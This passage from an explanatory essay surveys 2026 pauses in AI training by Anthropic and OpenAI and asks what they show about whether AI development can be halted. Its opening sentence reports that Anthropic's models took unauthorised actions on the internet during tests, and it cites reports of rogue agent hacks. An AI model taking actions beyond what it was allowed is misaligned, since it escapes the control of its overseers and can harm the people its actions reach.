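Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning in the summer, after its own models took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

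Anthropic's later delay is longer and concerns pretraining. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. (Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch had already mentioned a pretraining delay of more than a month for security reasons, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026). This may be the same delay.)

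| Company | What it paused | Length | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks in the summer | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days from September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January 2027 |

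Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Rojas (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, that customers can still use its existing models.

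These pauses show that companies can stop parts of AI development at least briefly, which the crudest version of the uninvention argument denies. Two leading companies withdrew their commitment to specific training runs while their rivals carried on. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic warned investors that delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, although one day's trading is little evidence of what investors thought of it.

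The pauses are much weaker evidence about a long halt. Both companies kept their staff, chips and products, and the pauses were too short for knowledge to be lost, so resuming was easy. Each company also chose what to stop and when to restart, so the pauses did not test whether inspectors could catch a developer that was unwilling to stop.

The six-week pause was also short compared with the pace of the field. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given result falls by about 12 per cent in six weeks, so Anthropic could recover part of the lost time by starting later with better methods. Amodei still called the delay "very substantial" in an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He reasoned that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of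 Chinese ones.

He has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. An extension of several months, while OpenAI and the Chinese companies kept training, would test whether a leading company can hold back even as its rivals overtake it.
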